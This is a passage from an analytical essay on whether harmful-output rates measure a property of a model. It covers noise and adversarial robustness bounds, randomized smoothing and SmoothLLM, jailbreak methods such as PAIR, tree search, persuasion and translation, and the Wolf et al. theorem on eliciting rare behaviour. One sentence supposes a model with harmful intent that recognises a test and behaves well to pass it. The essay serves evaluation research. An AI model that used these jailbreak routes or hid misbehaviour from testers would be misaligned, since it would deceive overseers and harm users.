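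The distance starts from a noisy picture rather than the original. A classifier could, for example, label every picture correctly until the noise is longer than about 390σ and always fail beyond that. About 1% of noisy pictures would then fail. Because the length of random noise hardly varies, the median noisy picture would be less than 2σ from the nearest failure, while the original would be about 390σ from it.

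Real classifiers are rarely that odd. If the boundary is flat, the formula gives the exact distance from the original picture to the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues checked this prediction by searching for the nearest failure to each test picture. On two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the prediction. For one ImageNet picture, the classifier gave a particular wrong label to 0.1% of draws with σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest picture with that label is 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, so a share that counts only one kind of failure can make the nearest failure look much farther away than it is.

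The relation has exceptions. Training made one classifier of handwritten digits more resistant to small deliberate changes, but no better in noise. However, when Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, none had improved the share in noise. For image classifiers, the share is thus a quick first check on a claim that a defence has moved the nearest failure farther away.

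### The same bound for characters

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a counterpart for sequences of n independently drawn items, such as characters. If a share μ of the texts fails, the mean number of characters that someone must change to turn a random text into a failing one is at most

√((n/2) · ln(1/μ)).

Let a be the mean number of character changes needed to reach the nearest failing text. Changing one character of a text alters its distance to the nearest failing text by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality limits how often such a quantity falls far below its mean, and here it implies that the distance is zero with probability at most e^(−2a²/n). The distance is zero exactly when the text itself fails, which happens with probability μ. So μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and solving for a gives the bound.

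For 100 characters and a share of 1%, the bound is about 15 changes. For one in a million, it is about 26.

Evaluators can learn little from these numbers about the neighbourhoods they use. Two noisy pictures typically lie about 549σ apart, so a failure within 2.33σ is much closer than expected by chance. But two versions of a request, each with five characters replaced, differ in at most ten positions, and both are within five changes of the original. If any version fails, a bound of 15 changes therefore adds nothing. Changing 15 characters in 100 can also make a request unreadable or turn it into a different one.

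The bound does not hold for rewordings because the words of a sentence depend on each other. Suppose a generator writes one of two 100-character sentences with equal probability, the sentences differ in 90 positions, and the model fails only on the second. The share is 50%, so the formula gives a mean of at most 5.9 changes. The true mean is 45, since half the draws need no changes and the other half need 90.

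Language models add another complication because their answers to the same prompt can vary. If the harmful share is S, at least a fraction S/2 of the versions must elicit harmful output with probability S/2 or more, since otherwise the average could not reach S. For a share of 1.2%, at least 0.6% of versions elicit harmful output at least 0.6% of the time. An evaluator can treat these versions as the failures in the theorem, but the model may still refuse the nearest one more than 99 times in 100.

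### When no draw fails

The flat-boundary formula also shows that a failure can be close to an input and still almost never turn up in a random sample. Suppose an evaluator tests a 224 by 224 picture with noise ten times as long as the distance from the picture to the boundary. The noise has a standard deviation of only a thirty-ninth of that distance in the direction of the boundary, so fewer than one draw in 10³⁰⁰ crosses the boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

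On two ImageNet classifiers, a simple attack found small changes that altered the labels of 94% and 97% of test pictures. For each of these pictures, Sutton and colleagues then drew 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the one the attack had found. At least one of the 2,000 altered the label for only 2.5% of the pictures on the first classifier and 1.4% on the second, so an evaluator relying on random noise would have judged nearly all of these vulnerable pictures safe.

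Those small percentages are still far larger than a flat boundary would produce. The gap is clearer on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, where 41% of vulnerable test pictures failed at least once. With a flat boundary, each draw would have about a one in 70 million chance of failing, and 2,000 draws would find a failure in about three pictures in 100,000. Either the boundaries curve towards the picture or the attack often missed the nearest failure. The theorem explains why random noise can miss a nearby failure, but it doesn't reliably predict how often.

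In an artificial task, there can be no doubt about what counts as a failure. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search still found errors on the inner sphere. These were an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

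Gilmer and colleagues also used a simpler network whose behaviour depends on 500 numbers. It makes no errors if and only if all 500 lie in a known range. After training on a million points, 325 were outside the range and the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. After training on a constant supply of new points, all 500 were inside the range, so the network made no errors, but no feasible number of random draws could distinguish it from the first network.

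### Between random noise and the attack

Between even noise and a deliberate attack there are many intermediate distributions, and in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* Rossolini (2026) uses them to measure how isolated a failure is. The method starts from a successful attack on a picture and takes the direction v of the change it made. It then draws random changes that lean towards v:

ξ ~ N(κv, I).

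Each draw is standard normal noise plus a vector of length κ, the concentration factor, in the attack's direction v. The evaluator rescales the draw to the size of the attack's change, adds it to the picture and checks the label. The directional perturbation risk is the share of draws that fail. When κ is zero, every direction is equally likely, so the risk is the ordinary share of failures across all directions. As κ grows, the draws get closer to the attack's change.

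As a reference value, Rossolini proposes the fourth root of the number of dimensions, which is about 20 for ImageNet pictures. The random part of a draw has a length of about 388 there, so a push of 20 still leaves the draw at an angle of about 87 degrees to the attack. These are the averages for one classifier, ResNet-50, on 2,000 pictures with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value:

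| Attack | Success rate | Share of draws failing at the reference κ | κ at which 25% of draws fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Twenty steps (PGD-20) | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

The twenty-step attack always succeeds, but the failures it finds are narrow, so a random change that is only biased towards them usually does no harm. The one-step attack has the lowest success rate but finds broader failures, so someone worried about a noisy camera would learn more from it. Pictures with a high risk at small values of κ were mostly ones that the classifier had labelled with low confidence.

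The reference value is partly a matter of judgement. Rossolini chose it from a range where a picture's risk still correlates fairly well with its risk under uniform noise, but where that correlation is already falling fast. The measure also needs a successful attack to start from, so it describes the inputs around a known failure and can't show that no failures exist.

### Voting over altered copies

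A developer can turn a share into a guarantee by changing the system. Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of each input, runs the model on all of them and returns the majority label. Let p be the share of copies of a picture that get the right label. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the known guarantee for normal noise: for any other picture at distance d, the share of copies with the right label is at least

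Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ turns a value back into a probability. If p is 99%, the right label keeps its majority up to a distance of 2.33σ.

An error rate of 1% in noise means that the original classifier has failures within 2.33σ of a typical noisy picture. It also guarantees that the voting system has no failures within the same distance of the original picture. Both can be true because a single failure doesn't decide a vote. The noisy copies are 388σ away from the picture, so moving the picture by 2.33σ barely shifts them, and the shifted copies can't include enough failures to change the majority.

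The evaluator has to estimate p from a sample and use the lower confidence limit. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the right label, the guarantee at 99% confidence reaches about 2.6σ. With a million copies and no errors, it reaches only about 4.4σ.

For text, the guarantees are much weaker. Chen and colleagues smooth a safety detector, a model that labels requests as harmful or harmless. One version makes copies of a request and hides each token with probability β. If an attacker changes d tokens, a copy of the changed request looks like a copy of the original only when all d are hidden, which happens with probability β^d. If the detector flags a share p of the original's copies, it is guaranteed to flag at least p − (1 − β^d) of the changed request's copies. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, even a detector that flags every copy of the original is guaranteed to flag only 1% of the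 changed request's copies.

A majority vote would not work with these numbers, so the system treats a request as harmful once the flagged share reaches 0.0046%. With that threshold and a million copies of each of 50 harmful requests, the guarantee for a GPT-4o detector covered an average of 2.0 changed tokens. In a check on six configurations, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average to zero. The low threshold also means the system needs a lot of computation, since an operator would need about 65,000 copies of a prompt for a 95% chance of seeing a single flag at that rate.

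A guarantee covering two changed tokens may be close to the most that can be expected for such short requests. In Chen and colleagues' annotation, the requests stay harmful under any changes to about 2.1 tokens on average, but changing one more can remove the harmful meaning. This limit comes from counting changed tokens, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. An attacker can also rewrite the whole request, which a two-token guarantee doesn't cover.

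### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies the voting idea to the language model itself. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, collects the answers and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. Its guarantee covers attacks that append a string of characters to a request and assumes that the string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of the string's characters have changed.

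Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Attack success fell as they changed more characters, but it never dropped to zero. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

ASR(k) = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if, among altered copies with at least k changed characters in the string, at most a fraction ε still succeed. This ε is a harmful share too, measured around a working attack instead of a plain request.

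In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator accepts an ε of 5%, and the curve falls below that at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters per copy. About 98% of copies then have at least six changes in the string, so each copy has at least a 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, chance of blocking the attack. The operator wants the vote to succeed at least 95% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, but by their formula three would be enough, and ten would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

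That last figure depends on every attack string having an ε of 5% or less, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. If 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the rest never survive six, the average is still 5%, but the vote fails on the same 5% of strings however many copies the operator makes. Attackers would have reason to look for those strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they note that PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences, would need a higher k. The SmoothLLM guarantee holds only for attacks that behave like the ones already measured, whereas normal-noise smoothing gives a guarantee for every input within a certain distance.

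### Most inputs or all of them

Because worst-case guarantees are hard to get, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose training classifiers to be right on most nearby inputs instead. They set a tolerance ρ and count an input as a failure only if more than a share ρ of its neighbourhood gets the wrong label. They argue that training against the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and can require arbitrarily large amounts of data, just to guard against a few rare events. On CIFAR-10, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when classifiers had to be right on 99% of the neighbourhood.

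Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, add that the worst-case measure ignores how bad the bad inputs are. Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect machines. One network withstands every possible disturbance on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random disturbances overall, and patients are better off with it even though it withstands every possible disturbance on far fewer scans. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a complement to worst-case risk, not a replacement, and their example involves no attacker.

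An attacker can exploit the tolerance. A 100-character request has 43.7 million variants with two characters changed, and at a tolerance of 1%, a model could give harmful answers to 437,000 of them and still count as robust. An attacker choosing variants at random would need about 100 tries to get a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues defend the worst-case standard because a model that meets it withstands every attack within the stated limits, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

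Both camps can cite the experiment with the spheres. Robey and colleagues use it as evidence that adversarial inputs occupy regions of tiny volume, and argue that those regions should therefore not dominate training. But the errors in those regions were also close to almost every point, and a search found them easily. Random disturbances are unlikely to land in such small regions, but an attacker who can follow the model's internal calculations may need only a few hundred steps to find an error there.

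A tolerance can still make sense against a limited attacker if the developer bases it on the number of tries the attacker gets. If an attacker gets 1,000 random tries before a ban and the developer accepts a 1% chance of success, ρ must be at most one in 100,000. If the attacker's method makes harmful inputs 1,000 times as likely as random drawing does, ρ must be at most one in 100 million. To show that ρ is that low, an evaluator would need about 300 million random draws without a harmful answer, and would still have to guess how much better the next attacker's method will be.

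## Whether the rate belongs to the model: the arguments

A developer who sets a tolerance has to guess how attackers will draw their inputs, and every harmful share rests on a similar choice. This suggests an argument that the share is a sampling artefact, with three premises:

1. The harmful share depends on the input distribution.
2. No input distribution is privileged over the others.
3. A quantity that depends on an arbitrary choice isn't a property of the model alone.

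If all three are true, the harmful share isn't a property of the model alone, and a ranking of models by harmful share partly reflects the evaluator's choices.

### Two models that change places

The first premise is true, and it affects rankings as well as rates. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 2% of versions with typos and 20% of rewordings, while model B does so for 10% and 4%. If a fraction t of the sample consists of typos, the harmful shares are

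A: 0.02t + 0.20(1 − t) = 0.20 − 0.18t

B: 0.10t + 0.04(1 − t) = 0.04 + 0.06t.

They are equal when 0.24t = 0.16, which gives t = 2/3.

| Typos in the sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 66.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 8.8% |

Model A scores better only if typos make up more than two thirds of the sample. An evaluator whose sample is 80% typos and one whose sample is 50% typos will disagree about which model is safer, however many inputs they draw.

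The order of real models can also depend on the generator, as it did for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in the tests by Addepalli and colleagues. When the two kinds of question are mixed, GPT-3.5 ranks ahead if more than about 23% are paraphrases.

An evaluator who can freely choose the distribution over nearby inputs can make the harmful share equal any value between the lowest and highest per-prompt success probabilities in the neighbourhood. Putting all the weight on one input, for example, makes the share equal to that input's probability. The highest probability is the worst case. One attraction of worst-case robustness is that it doesn't depend on the weights, but it still depends on which inputs the evaluator counts as nearby.

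### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old runner who smokes will die this year. The records of 60-year-olds give one figure, those of runners another, and those of smokers a third. The person belongs to all three classes, and the records don't show which class is the right one. Hájek (2007) writes in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that an event's probability can change depending on how the event is classified.

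The same thing happens with a reworded request that also contains a typo. It has a 2% chance of eliciting harmful output from model A if it is counted as a typo, and a 20% chance if it is counted as a rewording. The rate among requests with both changes could be 1% or 60%, and it can't be worked out from the two published figures.

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as one for frequentists, who define a probability as a relative frequency in some class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations face it too, including those that treat probabilities as propensities or as degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) holds that replacing propensities with degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because people still need to know which objective facts should constrain their beliefs. An evaluator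 therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the 2% a personal estimate.

For a language model, however, there is a smallest class, which consists of repeated runs of exactly the same prompt under the same settings. An evaluator can run that prompt 1,000 times, whereas nobody can send the same runner through the same year more than once. Once the settings and the judge are fixed, the per-prompt success probability doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the prompt. The problem returns only when someone wants a single number for many prompts, or a forecast for an untried prompt.

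*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once mitigates the reference class problem, and that statistical tools can then keep it small, although they can't settle any individual case. An evaluator with many prompts can apply this by checking separately whether forecast failure rates are right for typos, rewordings, short prompts and long prompts, without deciding which class matters most.

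Another partial remedy is to publish the separate rates. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024), a working document from a research project on such tests, suggests weighting scenarios by how likely they are and reporting how much the results vary between them. If the results vary a lot, it suggests splitting the scenarios into groups with more uniform results. With the two kinds of input weighted equally, model A has a mean rate of 11% and a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 7% and 3 points for model B. Readers who have both rates can apply their own weights. But the rewordings are themselves a mixture that depends on who or what wrote them, so splitting only reduces the problem.

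### Which distributions have a claim

The second premise is ambiguous about what might single out one distribution of nearby inputs. The model doesn't, because nothing inside model A determines how many typos its users will make, but the purpose of the measurement can.

Suppose a company's logs show that nine in ten altered harmful requests contain typos and the rest are rewordings. The company can then expect model A to produce harmful output for 3.8% of the altered requests and model B for 9.4%. Using a half-and-half mixture for this forecast would be a mistake, because it would give the wrong number of harmful answers.

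A threat model, which describes who might attack and by what means, can also settle the question. For an attacker who uses a program to reword requests, the relevant rates are 20% for A and 4% for B. If the attacker can choose between typos and rewordings and learns which works better, the relevant rates are each model's worst, 20% for A and 10% for B. Model B is then safer against deliberate attackers, even though A produces fewer harmful answers in the logged traffic.

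The prompts in the logs also depend partly on the model that was answering them, because people who get a refusal often reword their request and try again. If the company replaces model B with model A and attackers discover that rewording works, the 3.8% will soon be out of date.

Some comparisons don't need a privileged distribution. If a third model, C, fails on 1% of the typos and 3% of the rewordings, it has a lower failure rate than A and B in every mixture of typos and rewordings. GPT-4o likewise ranks above GPT-3.5 in every mixture of the two generators in the earlier tests, because it had the lower share with each. Partial knowledge of the mixture can also be enough. An evaluator who is sure that typos make up less than half of the relevant inputs can rank B above A.

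Such a ranking covers only the kinds of input tested. A new kind of input or a different selection of rewordings could reverse it unless C is at least as safe on every prompt, which few evaluators could show. Still, better results across many different input distributions give a model's developer a reason for confidence that one good average doesn't.

### Rates that belong to an arrangement

Even if no distribution over nearby inputs is privileged, the rate may be a real fact about the model together with the way inputs are chosen. A lopsided coin might land heads half the time when tossed and caught, but only 30% of the time when spun on a table. Neither figure belongs to the coin alone, but both are objective, and someone who bets on spins without knowing the 30% figure can lose money.

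Popper (1959), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, took a probability to be a propensity, meaning a disposition of a whole experimental arrangement to produce a certain outcome. A coin therefore has one propensity when tossed and another when spun. By analogy, a harmful share is a disposition of the model together with the input distribution, the generation settings and the judge.

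*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* objects that propensities can't explain what probability means, because nobody can explain what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probability. The objection applies whether a propensity shows itself in long-run frequencies or in the outcome of a single experiment, the two answers Popper gave. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants a definition, but it matters less to an evaluator, who can take the mathematics of probability for granted and needs only the claim that an arrangement has stable rates.

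On this view, the third premise is true but doesn't justify the word "artefact". If A and B receive the same rewordings under the same settings, and the judge treats both models' answers alike, the gap between 20% and 4% comes from the models. The label fits better when a rate differs for reasons unrelated to how the models behave, such as when one attack gets 392 tries per request and another gets one.

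But evaluators want more from a rate than Popper's view gives them. The coin's 30% is of no use to someone about to toss it. A rate can be real for one arrangement and uninformative about the next, but a propensity of the model, in the sense that matters for safety, has to explain and predict its behaviour beyond the inputs tested.

### Inferring a trait from graded situations

Psychologists who test people face a similar problem, because the fraction of correct answers depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory handles this by giving each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimating the ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the propensities of language models, treating each propensity as a latent trait, a position θ on a scale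 that can't be observed directly. The paper also criticises the usual practice of reporting a single rate, because the rate changes with the benchmark's mixture of situations and can reflect what a model is able to do as well as what it tends to do.

The standard formula for abilities gives the probability of success on item i as

P = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ sets how sharply success rises with ability. At θ = bᵢ, the probability is one half.

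For abilities, more is always better. Many propensities can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The probability of success is high only between them:

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²,

where r is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope a′ keeps it near one half at the limits even when the band is narrow.

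One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average. A reckless model picks the third option and an overcautious model picks the first, so the item has a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 2 succeeds about 17% of the time.

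The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed results most likely. If yᵢ is 1 for a success on item i and 0 for a failure, and pᵢ(θ) is the probability from the formula, it is the θ that maximises

Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ(θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ(θ))].

In the study, GPT-4.1 set the limits for each item from written rubrics, so the limits didn't depend on how the tested models performed. The study used about 250 items for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and giving answers beyond one's knowledge.

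A hypothetical case shows how the trait differs from a raw rate. Let θ be a model's caution and b the caution needed to handle a harmful prompt safely, with no upper limit and a slope of 1. A model with θ = 1 gives harmful answers to 12% of mild prompts (b = −1) and 88% of forceful ones (b = 3). Its share of harmful answers is 19.5% on a test with nine mild prompts for every forceful one, and 50% on an even mixture. Apart from chance variation, both tests give the same estimate, θ = 1, because the formula accounts for prompt difficulty.

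However, the formula still can't rank models A and B. When caution has no upper limit, the more cautious model does at least as well on every prompt. A does better on typos and B on rewordings, so no single scale of caution can describe both. If this reversal isn't due to chance or judge errors, the models differ in at least two traits, and combining them into one score again requires choosing weights. Checking for such reversals is therefore a useful test of whether a harmful share reflects one underlying tendency.

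None of the four propensities in the study concerns harmful requests. Applying the method to such requests would require a rubric for rating how strongly each altered prompt pushes a model towards compliance. A rubric like this is conceivable for persuasion or emotional pressure. It looks much harder to write for random typos, because their effect probably depends on how each model splits words into tokens, which a reader can't see from the text.

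The estimate can also fail when the results are too uniform. If a model refuses all 1,000 prompts, the one-sided formula has no best-fitting level of caution, because every increase in θ fits the data slightly better. One fit by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave −13.7 with an uncertainty of 393, on a scale whose labelled levels run from −3 to 3. The harmful share is more informative here, because 1,000 refusals still put an upper limit of 0.3% on it.

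θ does not necessarily belong to the model alone either. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used seven system prompts to move each model from one end of a scale to the other. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the requested level and the estimated level was 0.9 or higher. So the estimate describes a model under a particular system prompt, much as Popper's propensities describe an arrangement. One advantage of the estimate is that it does not depend on the mixture of test items, provided the formula is right, and estimates from one benchmark helped predict behaviour on others.

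### Failing under pressure and trying to do harm

A tendency to give harmful answers may or may not involve anything like an intention. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* uses "propensity" only for what a model does and leaves its motives to a different kind of test. It quotes a definition from the evaluation group Apollo Research, which gives GPT-3.5 as an example. The model has a propensity not to produce harmful content because it usually refuses to, even though a jailbreak shows that it has the capability.

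Some researchers who study misaligned intent exclude jailbreaks for related reasons. They want to know whether a model would act against its developer's wishes of its own accord, and in a jailbreak the harmful aim comes from the user. An action also counts as evidence of bad intent only if the model understands what it is doing, since a mistake can have the same result. A single harmful answer can have many explanations, including confusion, playing a role and pursuing a goal. To choose between them, researchers need an explicit account of how the model makes decisions, one that also predicts what it will do in new situations.

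*Automation collapse*, an essay on using AI to do alignment research, applies this distinction to nearby inputs. It considers an AI system that tests other models with honeypots, staged situations meant to reveal misaligned behaviour. If the tested model is mostly aligned but easy to jailbreak, the testing system could search through paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one triggers bad behaviour. That paraphrase would look like something that might occur naturally, but the essay calls it a "fake honeypot" because its exact wording is very unlikely to come up in practice.

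A commenter asks why the jailbreak would be fake, since a paraphrase that is natural and close to a realistic prompt should be realistic too. The answer in the thread is that the jailbreak is real but might not be much evidence of intentional misalignment. Someone who rejects every model that can be jailbroken has a good reason to reject this one, but the jailbreak would mislead someone who would accept a model with good intentions and weak defences.

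A calculation supports that answer. Assume that a model with harmful intent would misbehave on 20% of the paraphrases, and a well-meaning but fragile model on 0.1%. A single paraphrase drawn at random is then 200 times as likely to trigger bad behaviour in the first model as in the second. But a search through 10,000 paraphrases will almost certainly find at least one that triggers bad behaviour in each model, so knowing only that the search succeeded doesn't help distinguish them. Counting the successful paraphrases would, because there would be about 2,000 for the first model and about 10 for the second.

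The commenter is still right that nearness matters. A failure on an ordinary paraphrase shows that some ordinary users could run into it, unlike a failure on a string of nonsense. The 20% is also only an assumption, because a model with harmful intent that recognised the test might misbehave on none of the paraphrases.

Other researchers regard jailbreaks as direct evidence of inner misalignment, meaning that training has given a model a different aim from the intended one, and the difference shows when conditions change. They point out that the rule against helping people cause serious, foreseeable harm is simple and common in the training data, and that developers have spent years reinforcing it. Yet some models that refuse a request in plain English will comply when it is written in a rare language, in the past tense or inside a data format. These researchers argue that a model that had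 learned the rule would recognise the same harm in each version, and they conclude that the models learned a narrower rule that happened to produce refusals in training. They reject the explanation that the models only lack robustness, because the models can often identify the request as harmful and comply anyway.

This argument is stronger for some jailbreaks than for others. Many deceive the model, for instance with a false story that would justify answering if it were true. A model fooled this way may be gullible without having bad values, just as a kind person can fall for a fraud. Other jailbreaks get the model to write as a different character, which may leave its usual character unchanged, although the company's service has still produced harmful text. Translating a request or changing its format or tense provides neither a false reason to answer nor a new character, so jailbreaks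 that work this way are better evidence for a narrow substitute.

Harmful shares could help here if evaluators measured them separately for each kind of change to the prompt. A model that fails only when the prompt contains a false justification has a problem with judging evidence. One that fails just as often when a few letters are missing has learned to refuse based on surface features. Neither result shows that the model has a harmful aim of its own. The jailbreak evidence supports the claim that training often produces a narrower rule than developers intended much more strongly than the claim that the model is pursuing a different goal. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a 2026 study of ten "alignment failures", which include complying with jailbreaks but list it separately from power seeking and deception.

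### A theorem about behaviour of low probability

Whatever a failure reveals about intent, a developer might hope that making it rare enough also makes it hard to trigger. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that counts against this hope. They write the probabilities that an unprompted model assigns to texts as a mixture of two components:

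P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved component, with weight α, and P₊ is the well-behaved one. Each sentence has a score between −1 and 1, with higher scores for better behaviour. The theorem has two conditions. First, the average score of P₋ must be at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. Second, the components must stay distinguishable: for each further sentence drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must be more than β on average.

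Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

The proof relies on how a prompt changes the components' weights. Text that is likely under P₋ but unlikely under P₊ shifts the model towards P₋, and each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β. With β = 2 and ε = 0.01, ten sentences are enough if α is one in a million, and 17 if it is one in a trillion. Extreme rarity therefore gives little protection, because the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

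Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea by training a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and prompting the original with sentences the copy generated. For traits such as disagreeableness, the original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, and adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. For the Llama family, they estimated that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.01, the formula then gives between one and eight sentences.

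A further theorem shows that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ have the same effect, provided the log ratio between the components doesn't vary too much. With the values from the experiment, prompts longer than five sentences would succeed at least 90% of the time. That rate applies to an input distribution made of bad text, and the same model can still have a tiny harmful share among versions of a request with two characters changed.

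If both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a prompt can make the model about as bad as the component P₋. If P₋ itself misbehaves half the time, the prompt won't produce misbehaviour every time. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so an answer could begin badly and end in a refusal. People often cite the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that users can bring out any behaviour of nonzero probability almost with certainty, and the paper's own summary comes close to this claim.

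Critics object that the result proves little about security. It is unsurprising that a prompt made of bad text leads to more bad text, and a system can be defensible even if a dangerous input exists. Every locked computer can be opened with its password, but the lock works because the password is too hard to find. A model's security likewise depends on how hard the dangerous prompt is to find. Some behaviours may also have a probability so low that no one could ever draw an example to build a prompt from.

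The experiment partly answers the point about the effort an attack takes, because a retrained copy of the model was enough to write effective prompts. But Wolf and colleagues had access to the model's parameters, and they tested personality traits and political opinions, not requests for dangerous instructions. Their conditions may also fail in a chat service. Any model can be split mathematically into two components, but both might assign the same probability to a user's message and differ only in how they answer it. Such a message would leave the components' weights unchanged, and the service may not let users write the model's side of the conversation. In a real conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies shift weight back toward the well-behaved component, and Wolf and colleagues prove that an attacker then needs more text.

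Where the conditions hold, the weight α comes close to what the artefact argument rules out, a quantity that doesn't depend on an outside choice of inputs. Once someone has fixed the split into components, the model's own probabilities for texts supply the distribution. But α would be a poor measure of vulnerability, because with β = 2, making it a million times smaller adds only about seven sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

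## Whether rates carry over to other inputs and models: the tests

A harmful share that reflects a propensity of the model should pass four tests.

| Test | What a propensity predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | New inputs from the same distribution give the same share | The two shares differ by more than sampling error |
| Model rankings | Models keep roughly the same order in different neighbourhoods | Models change places more often than chance and judge errors can explain |
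| Held-out inputs | A model's share on some inputs improves the forecast for other inputs | The forecast is no better than the average over all models |
| Controlled changes | The share changes when the model does, but not with details such as the random seed | An irrelevant detail moves the share as much as a different model does |

The fresh-sample test is the easiest to pass. If 1,000 versions of a request yield 12 harmful answers and another 1,000 yield 30, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so something other than the sample has probably changed. But passing shows only that the measurement is repeatable. Many sampling artefacts are repeatable too, because an evaluator who samples twice from the same unrepresentative distribution will get about the same misleading share both times.

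### Three Claude models under four kinds of attack

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same list of harmful requests for every kind of attack. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed the success.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
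| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR), incomplete runs | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates come closest to measuring the share of nearby inputs that elicit harmful output. They produce six altered versions of each request, and their success rate is the average of that share across requests, with all six versions weighted equally. In 46,956 tries per model, the templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. The two adaptive attacks, PAIR and TAP, produced 76% of the confirmed failures for Opus 4.8 and 92% for Fable 5. Including persuasion attacks raises these percentages to 94% and 97%.

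The templates' success rate against a model doesn't carry over to other attacks. Tree search succeeded 50 times as often as the templates against Opus 4.8 and about 140 times as often against Fable 5. The two models still rank in the same order, with Fable 5 having the lower rate in every row.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are harder to rank. They are almost tied under tree search, but Fable 5.1 is much more vulnerable to persuasion. With those two attacks combined, Opus 4.8 failed on 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts and Fable 5.1 on 1.2%, but on criminal and economic requests Opus 4.8 failed 8.2% of the time and Fable 5.1 13.5%. The order also depends on the judging rule. Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher failure rate if one judge's vote is enough (10.4% against 9.9%), but Fable 5.1's rate is about three times as high if all five must agree (4.1% against 1.4%).

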